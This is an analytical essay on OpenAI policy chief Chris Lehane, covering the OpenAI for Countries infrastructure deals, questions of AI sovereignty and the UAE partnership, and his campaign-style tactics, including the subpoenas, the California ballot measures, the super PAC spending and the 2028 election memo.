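- **A Stargate site.** In OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company promised a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites.
- **OpenAI as anchor tenant.** In Norway, the data center company Nscale and the investor Aker would own a 230-megawatt site, and OpenAI would be an "initial offtaker", meaning an early customer for its capacity. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the target was 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.
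- **ChatGPT for schools or government.** Estonia agreed to provide ChatGPT in its schools, which requires no new building.

The first two overlap more than their names suggest. Hemmadi grouped Britain with the UAE as a Stargate country, but in *Introducing Stargate UK* OpenAI promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000.

### Canada and the timber from Maine

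Canada is in one of Lehane's inner circles. But by October 2025 a trade dispute had soured its relations with Washington, and its government wanted to depend less on American companies for AI. Lehane went to Toronto to argue that OpenAI could help. He met Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who had said that "sovereignty is not solitude." Solomon's government had committed $2 billion to computing capacity.

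Lehane, who grew up in Maine, told The Canadian Press, in a story carried by CKOM, that the state shipped its trees around the world as lumber and often bought them back as furniture for several times what the trees had cost. He said Canada risked doing the same with AI if it just built data centers and shipped "the power to other parts of the world". Canada was "way ahead" on talent and energy, he said, and needed to turn them into economic development at home. He told Hemmadi that this meant getting older industries such as forestry, energy and finance to use AI. Of his five inputs, Canada was short only of chips and data.

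The parable hurts OpenAI's case at least as much as it helps it. In AI, the timber is electricity and researchers, and the furniture is the model OpenAI sells. If Canada powers a data center and then buys ChatGPT subscriptions, it is still supplying the raw material and buying back the finished product from an American company. Some of Canada's talent had also already left. Lehane joked to BetaKit that the San Francisco office was full of Blue Jays shirts that week because Canadians there were following their baseball team.

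The best answer is that most of the value may come from using AI, just as factories gained more from electricity than power companies did. That seems largely right, but it's a reason for Canadian firms to adopt whichever model is good and cheap. It doesn't show that Canada needs OpenAI to build there.

OpenAI's more practical offer was to be a customer. Lehane said that the company wanted to be "a constructive partner" and would follow the government's lead on the form of the partnership. Dev Saxena, an OpenAI adviser based in Ottawa, said that developers need "a critical mass of demand" to make sovereign computing projects viable. If OpenAI becomes the first tenant of a Canadian-owned data center, the owner can borrow against the contract, and Canada keeps the building if OpenAI leaves. This arrangement would protect Canada from Maine's fate better than an OpenAI-owned site would.

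### Australia

Later that month Lehane closed the SXSW conference in Sydney with a talk predicting that within 25 years AI would have cured cancer and given everyone a good life. He conceded that some workers would lose their jobs, but said new marketplaces for training and certification would help them. In Startup Daily's *SXSW Sydney ends with AI optimism* (2025), George Hedon, the founder of Pause Fest and the Pause Awards, objected that OpenAI was disrupting people's industries and would now sell them the tools to survive.

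The agreement that followed on 4 December included such training. In *Introducing OpenAI for Australia*, OpenAI (2025) said it would offer AI courses to more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses through the retailers Coles and Wesfarmers and the Commonwealth Bank. It also signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, an Australian data center company, to develop a large AI campus in western Sydney. OpenAI "intends to be an initial offtaker" there, as it had in Norway.

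The startup part of the deal was smaller than the program's launch had implied. In May OpenAI had proposed a national fund that would include its own capital. Under the deal, Australian startups were to get mentoring and up to $15,000 each in credits for OpenAI's products. This costs OpenAI far less than investing in the startups and encourages them to build on its models.

### Fewer sites, more software

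OpenAI paused its British project on 9 April 2026 while limiting its spending before a planned stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI said it would proceed when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI's concerns about regulation were mainly about copyright. Six months earlier, Lehane had told Australians that copyright law wouldn't keep OpenAI out of their country. Energy costs may have been the real obstacle in Britain, but other governments now have some reason to discount Lehane's assurance.

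Norway's site lost OpenAI as a direct customer the following week. OpenAI had never finalized its agreement with Nscale, and Microsoft took the capacity instead, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI now plans to rent the capacity through Microsoft, which it finds cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe*.

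The Abu Dhabi site is the furthest along, though OpenAI's part in it is uncertain. In the spring its developers expected the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. By September the developers were promising the fourth quarter, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The United States had been at war with Iran since February. Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target.

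Emirati officials responded by revising the plan for the wider five-gigawatt campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They expect to finish the first gigawatt with extra protection, but will probably spread the rest around the country and may put some of it underground. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress". Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that its side of the deal appeared to be on hold, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026).

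Deals for software and training have fared better. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* lists Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and the UAE among the places moving ahead with ChatGPT in education. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to run OpenAI for Countries. Lehane said then that the program had worked with more than 50 countries, according to Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*. He was counting work such as training and safety standards, so the number is weak evidence of construction. Within weeks, in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) stressed the gap between countries that use AI well and those that don't. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Chile is non-binding and sets no investment amount. It covers training for civil servants and help for startups, according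 to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*.

This is an odd result for a program that grew out of the idea that infrastructure is destiny, because most of what has survived is software, which can run on computers in another country. American influence has not necessarily suffered, since Microsoft took over in Norway and Google is taking Nscale's London data center, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink*. But in Paris Lehane had called the leading AI company "absolutely critical" to winning the competition with China, and in Europe the United States seems to have managed with other American companies in OpenAI's place.

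### How sovereign is sovereign AI?

OpenAI describes the program as a way for countries to gain sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity they control themselves. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s plan for democratic AI* objected that the US government would in effect be approving another country's "sovereign" project. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* quoted the investor Nathan Benaich, who went further and argued that "the harder nations push for AI independence, the deeper their dependencies become". He gave Stargate UAE as an example.

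Saxena replies that no country can build everything from minerals to applications, so each should specialize and find partners for the rest. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) likewise treat sovereignty as a spectrum. They are right, but some specialties give a country much more leverage than others. The Netherlands makes chip-printing machines that nobody else can supply, so its partners have to take its wishes seriously. Electricity, which Lehane praised Canada for having, is easier to find elsewhere.

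On a panel covered in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described how the company and countries would divide the work: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Countries can control some things, such as the language ChatGPT uses and which public services adopt it. But OpenAI can also withdraw what it supplies, as Britain found. Norway was less exposed because other companies owned the site and could find another tenant.

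Keeping data in the country also protects it less than it might seem. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it. Ferrari (2026) pointed out in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that OpenAI could produce them because they were on its servers. A server in Toronto would not necessarily change this, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can demand data that a US provider controls even when it stores the data abroad. OpenAI was also arguing at the time that a copyright suit by Canadian publishers belonged in an American court, which was hard to reconcile with its offer to strengthen Canada's sovereignty.

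As Ferrari's title suggests, a government that wants to own its AI outright may do best with a Chinese model it can download and run on its own machines. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42, said on Kwon's panel that countries could use open models for uses such as government services when other options cost too much. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said. This is a serious problem for Lehane's theory, because the model that gives a country the most control may be one he classes as autocratic.

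A partner country can fairly claim sovereignty even if it uses ChatGPT, provided it owns its data center, holds its own records and can switch to another model. OpenAI's launch terms did not guarantee any of these three conditions.

### The United Arab Emirates and democratic AI

The UAE is a federation of monarchies. The president's brother, who is also the national security adviser, controls G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi project. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". When Axios raised that line at the launch, Lehane said, "We do want to make sure we're protecting individual freedoms," but didn't explain how.

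In February 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were developing a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. Ordinary users would still get the global version, and OpenAI planned to tell them when it restricted content because of local law. That safeguard is useful because people who know an answer has been withheld can look for it elsewhere. But if the government version promotes the monarchy's views, it is hard to see how OpenAI could call that version democratic under the company's own definition.

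Hendrix quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had warned at the launch that working with governments would make it hard to protect human rights against their demands. He also quoted Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who objected to the American side of the partnership. She argued that technology companies supporting the Trump administration were helping to undermine the rule of law. The Preamble's *Partnering with an Authoritarian Regime* asked whether customizing AI for an authoritarian government might just make censorship more efficient.

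Kwon's defense is that engaging with undemocratic governments can push them towards openness, according to Red Hot Cyber. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* supports the more cautious view that Gulf partnerships could carry democratic values if the partners build in transparency and accountability. Both arguments depend on OpenAI being willing to refuse some requests. Refusing has become commercially harder, because MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026).

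Lehane's theory explains the rivalry with China better. The UAE, a swing state, chose a side when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. But it did so because Washington made that a condition, and it may not have sided with the US completely. Lawfare described a visit to China by 140 senior Emirati officials to discuss investments, including in emerging technologies.

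The deal therefore gives the United States more influence in the Gulf without making AI there more democratic. OpenAI came close to stating that it prioritized American influence over democracy in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), which opens with a letter from Lehane. It wrote that building enough infrastructure was vital to ensuring that the world's AI used "American rather than PRC technology".

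## How Lehane applies election campaign methods to AI policy

Lehane approaches AI policy much as he once approached elections. In his advice about the long-shot candidate, he told Altman to show a public that hardly knew him what his values were. He told Albergotti that he had also given talks at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator Altman used to run, urging founders to think about policy and communications early.

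Lehane set out the defensive side of his thinking in *Masters of Disaster* (2012), which he wrote with Mark Fabiani, his partner since the Clinton White House, and the filmmaker Bill Guttentag. They argue that crisis is "a constant state of nature" and that anyone who doesn't fight back will lose their reputation. Lehane and Guttentag also taught a course on damage control that autumn, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012).

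The book has ten rules, most of which come with a limit. As excerpted in Throughline Group's *The Ten Commandments Of Damage Control* (2013), the ninth rule is to "expose the real agenda of your opposition", but with "no civilian casualties". The tenth is to go after opponents who misrepresent you, but only if you have them "dead to rights".

Lehane put it more bluntly in a talk at Amherst College, quoted in Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. He said you have to make public who is behind the criticism and how they stand to benefit, so that critics "pay some type of price". When his interviewer suggested, "You fight back and you make it hurt," Lehane replied, "That's exactly right."

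### Airbnb, Fairshake and The New Yorker

Charles Duhigg profiled Lehane in an October 2024 New Yorker article about how technology companies had learned to influence elections. Lehane told him that unions and political parties are strong because they can "organize and really turn out large numbers of voters", according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). Internet platforms have far more users than unions or parties have members.

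Airbnb had already tried this in 2015, when San Francisco voted on Proposition F, which would have tightened limits on short-term rentals. Lehane spent heavily to mobilize the company's hosts and customers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. Voters rejected the measure.

Lehane helped set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which relied instead on spending money against politicians the industry saw as enemies. A former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase told Duhigg that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and aimed at what politicians care about most, "reelection". One political operative described the crypto lobby's approach as threatening to end the career of anyone even slightly critical. Emilie Choi, chief operating officer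 of Coinbase, where Lehane is on the board, told Lapowsky that crypto was "on the brink of extinction" in the US before he helped.

Duhigg's profile stunned some OpenAI employees who hadn't known Lehane's history, and one former employee remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" Lehane joked about the profile when Albergotti asked why it said so much about his hair and teeth, saying that his 18-year-old had read the whole article and replied only by calling him "Baldy". Asked whether he had liked it, he answered "Res ipsa loquitur", a legal phrase meaning "the thing speaks for itself". Neither of them brought up the threats.

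Lehane uses much of the same method at OpenAI. He reduces an issue to a choice between two sides and looks for support beyond elected officials. He also brings critics' motives and backers into the argument. If opponents propose a measure he dislikes, he can propose a rival one and then claim credit for the compromise. OpenAI denies that he was involved in some of the examples people cite.

### Choosing sides and finding supporters

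Lehane told Albergotti that AI policy "all comes down to a simple construct": whether democratic AI will prevail over autocratic AI. This framing is useful in debates about exports or data centers, but less useful against an American parent worried about chatbots, because hardly anyone in American politics advocates autocratic AI. In domestic debates, Lehane has therefore tended to describe two extremes and place OpenAI between them.

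Lehane applied campaign methods to AI policy in *How to Win as an AI Populist*, a January 2026 essay for candidates in that year's midterm elections. He wrote that a growing number of them had asked him what an AI agenda should look like. Jones (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* that Lehane urged both parties to drop the labels "accelerationist" (for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) and "doomer" (for people who expect it to end in disaster). In their place he offered a "fair chance" agenda, which included free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains and support for public-benefit corporations. OpenAI had converted its own business into a public-benefit corporation three months earlier.

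Free access would help people who can't afford a subscription. It would also give OpenAI more users, and Lehane expects users to become supporters. He later wrote that regular users of AI tend to trust it more than people who rarely use it. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so the pattern doesn't show that free access to ChatGPT would win supporters. ChatGPT's users also don't have the same stake as Airbnb's hosts. Proposition F threatened the hosts' income, whereas a law requiring OpenAI to undergo a safety audit wouldn't obviously take anything away from someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails.

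### The subpoenas

The clearest dispute over exposing critics' backers began with OpenAI's December 2024 plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Several nonprofits objected, including Nathan Calvin's group, Encode, which filed a brief against the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI then subpoenaed leaders of several of the nonprofits. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home. It demanded documents about any communications with Musk, including about SB 53, the California safety bill Encode supported.

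Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate advocates of a bill that would bind the company, and denied that Musk funded Encode. The known connection between Musk and Encode is indirect, through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk that has funded Encode and has received money from Musk in the past. The institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, which ran Lapowsky's article and disclosed the funding in it.

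OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a competitor was paying for opposition to its restructuring. That reason is much weaker when it comes to asking for documents about a state safety bill. Lehane's book sets the standard of having an opponent "dead to rights", and a grant from an organization that once took Musk's money falls well short of it.

None of this shows that Lehane ordered the subpoenas. OpenAI said its legal team, not Lehane, handles discovery, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". People who know Lehane inferred a connection because the tactic resembles what he recommended at Amherst. An unnamed friend, imitating Lehane's attitude rather than quoting him, spoke of wanting to sue every nonprofit funded by "a competing billionaire".

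In the lawsuit by Adam Raine's family, OpenAI requested relatives' mental health records and guest lists from his memorial service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, thought the requests looked like opposition research, the gathering of damaging information about a rival, but said he had no evidence that Lehane was involved. OpenAI said Lehane was not involved.

### Two ballot measures become one

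Lehane's role in the California ballot fight is much clearer, because OpenAI confirmed it. In fall 2025, Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and technology, proposed a state ballot measure on AI and child safety. Months later, OpenAI introduced a less extensive measure. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Lapowsky that Lehane led that decision and that it came from "urgency around protecting kids".

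Common Sense called OpenAI's measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". A rival measure can hurt the original even if it never passes. Both sides must pay to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures, and voters who face two similar proposals may reject both. If both pass and conflict, the one with more votes takes precedence under California law. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm Common Sense with a long, confusing contest.

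The two sides instead agreed on a joint measure that would require AI companies to estimate or verify users' ages and adopt other safeguards for children. Jim Steyer, Common Sense's chief executive, has known Lehane for years, and Lehane once worked as a strategist for Steyer's brother Tom. Jim Steyer now praised Lehane for understanding that "lives are at stake". Asked whether he stood by his group's earlier criticism, he replied, "We said what we said. Period." Several child safety and civil society groups spoke out about the joint measure.

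Bourgeois called the joint proposal the country's strongest youth AI safety measure and said it was "exactly what we set out to achieve". But if OpenAI had wanted this compromise all along, it could have gone to Common Sense before writing a weaker text. The rival measure more likely gave OpenAI bargaining power, since Common Sense could avoid an expensive fight by accepting changes. The negotiated measure may still have been better for children than a stricter one that OpenAI spent millions to defeat.

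California put new rules for companion chatbots into law by another route in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It raised $125 million that year. Brockman and his wife, Anna, have given it $25 million. Revolving Door Project says this is roughly a third of the super PAC's funding, though it would be a fifth of the 2025 total. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC.

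Accounts of Lehane's part in Leading the Future vary in strength:

- Lapowsky reports that its founders created it with his input and modeled it on Fairshake, and cites The Information's report that he "provides informal advice".
- The Wall Street Journal reported that he was involved in "initial conversations" about the need to shape industry-friendly policies.
- Revolving Door Project claims that setting up the super PAC was one of his first acts at OpenAI. It quotes only the Journal's line in support, and the launch came a year after he took over global policy.

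The evidence therefore supports calling Lehane an adviser to Leading the Future, but not the person who runs it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, did not direct Leading the Future and had no "visibility into their operations". It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that employees were free to advise political groups in a personal capacity too. It didn't mention Lehane. His reported advice could count as personal, but it is hard to separate a company's political views from the private political advice of the executive who runs its policy work.

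The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. As with Fairshake, the attack had little to do with the industry's actual complaint. The ads accused Bores of helping the immigration agency ICE carry out deportations, because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company with an ICE contract. Bores says he quit over that contract. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, co-founded Palantir.

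Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores more than a year before the midterms. Bores thought the group wanted to "scare anyone else from taking action", and he told Semafor that his opponents sounded "terrified" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). His explanation is plausible because defeating him could not undo the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed six months before the primary.

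Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. He won 35% of the vote and finished just over 4,000 votes behind Micah Lasher. Opponents had spent more than $8 million against him, and the ads may have made the difference in a race that close. But Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, so the result doesn't prove that the spending worked.

Even if it did, politicians may be harder to scare over AI than over crypto. Semafor noted that only a small minority of Americans own crypto, whereas anger about AI was growing quickly among voters of both parties. A politician attacked by an AI super PAC can therefore use the attack to raise money and win votes. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht, who was looking for a better form of accelerationism, concluded that the super PACs had meant to create "a climate of fear" but had produced defiance.

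Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, also complicated Lehane's message. While he was encouraging large states to pass matching laws, it was campaigning for a national framework to override them. Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the two efforts are consistent if what matters to the industry is who writes the rules. That argument fits the lobbying over SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than OpenAI's later support for outside audits, which Lehane had not asked for.

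Employees objected too. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a staff revolt over Brockman. The account begins on the day Kwon previewed the June statement for employees.

### The argument over "doomers"

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would make humanity extinct. According to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026), Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences".

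Lehane described two extremes. One group promises that everyone will live by the beach and paint watercolors. The other, "which I would call the doomers", has "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Three months earlier, he had advised candidates to stop using the label "doomers".

Lehane had good reason to be alarmed by the violence, and he also criticized the industry, saying it had to explain much better how AI would help people. But whether a warning is irresponsible depends on whether it is true and how people express it, not on whether a violent person believes it. Lehane said that several extreme predictions had not come true, and Angelo cites a study of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. That is evidence against claims of immediate mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on extinction, the subject of the manifesto.

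The label also doesn't cover some of the people making gloomy predictions. Angelo's examples of frightening job predictions come from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In an NBC News poll at the time, 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, so the industry's problem went well beyond a small group of pessimists. Lehane himself raised the danger of recursive self-improvement in September, and that is hard to explain without describing some dark possibilities.

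### The 2028 memo

Politico published Lehane's memo *2028* on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, and OpenAI posted it two days later. In the memo, Lehane (2026) predicts that AI will be the top issue of the next presidential election. He compares that race with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a New Deal to people who felt powerless. He asks candidates five questions, about safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China.

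He supports the argument with polling, some of which is his own.

| Finding | Where Lehane says it comes from |
|---|---|
| 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choices in 2026 | Polling he has "seen" |
| Voters prefer someone who leads their party on AI policy to someone who follows it, by 25 points | Polling he has "done" |
| 66% support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards; 24% favor a pause | Not stated separately, but follows directly from his own polling |
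| 81% say AI couldn't have a soul; 15% say it could | Not stated |

Lehane presents the third result as support for continued development. But if 53 of the 66 points come from people who want stronger safeguards, only 13% of voters want development to continue without them. Together, those who want stronger safeguards and those who favor a pause make up 77% of voters, all of whom want more restraint than they see now. A candidate could reasonably read this as a mandate for strict regulation. Lehane doesn't give the question wording or sample size with these figures, and wording can easily sway answers about AI, since "continued development" sounds more reasonable than "faster development".

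Lehane is most worried about data centers. By early October, he writes, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned them. According to Stanciuc, he imagines a 2028 Democratic event at which candidates must raise their hands if they support a moratorium. In this scenario, the United States could lose its lead to China six months later for lack of computing power, and the pledge could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq".

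The comparison to the Iraq War works well as a warning to ambitious Democrats. Hillary Clinton's vote for the war looked safe in 2002 and hurt her badly against Barack Obama in 2008. But the senators who voted for it were partly persuaded by urgent claims about a foreign threat, and the central claim, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was false. Lehane is also asking politicians to act on an urgent claim about a foreign threat. The history is at least as good a reason to check how large China's advantage would be as to oppose a moratorium. Congress could also lift a moratorium much more easily than it could end a war.

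The memo also repeats a step from the Amherst talk. Lehane writes that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations posting claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. Exposing such operations is worthwhile, but a foreign government repeating a complaint doesn't make it false. OpenAI took this one seriously enough to propose, days later, that data center developers pay for their own electricity.

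In response, Lehane proposes a "third path" between people who would let AI advance "without speed limits" and people who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite". He says it would keep humans in charge and help people use AI instead of shielding them from it. The 24% who want a pause fit neither description, since most of them could want elected officials to impose it. Under the safety promises Lehane made in September, OpenAI's executives would still decide when the company had to slow down.
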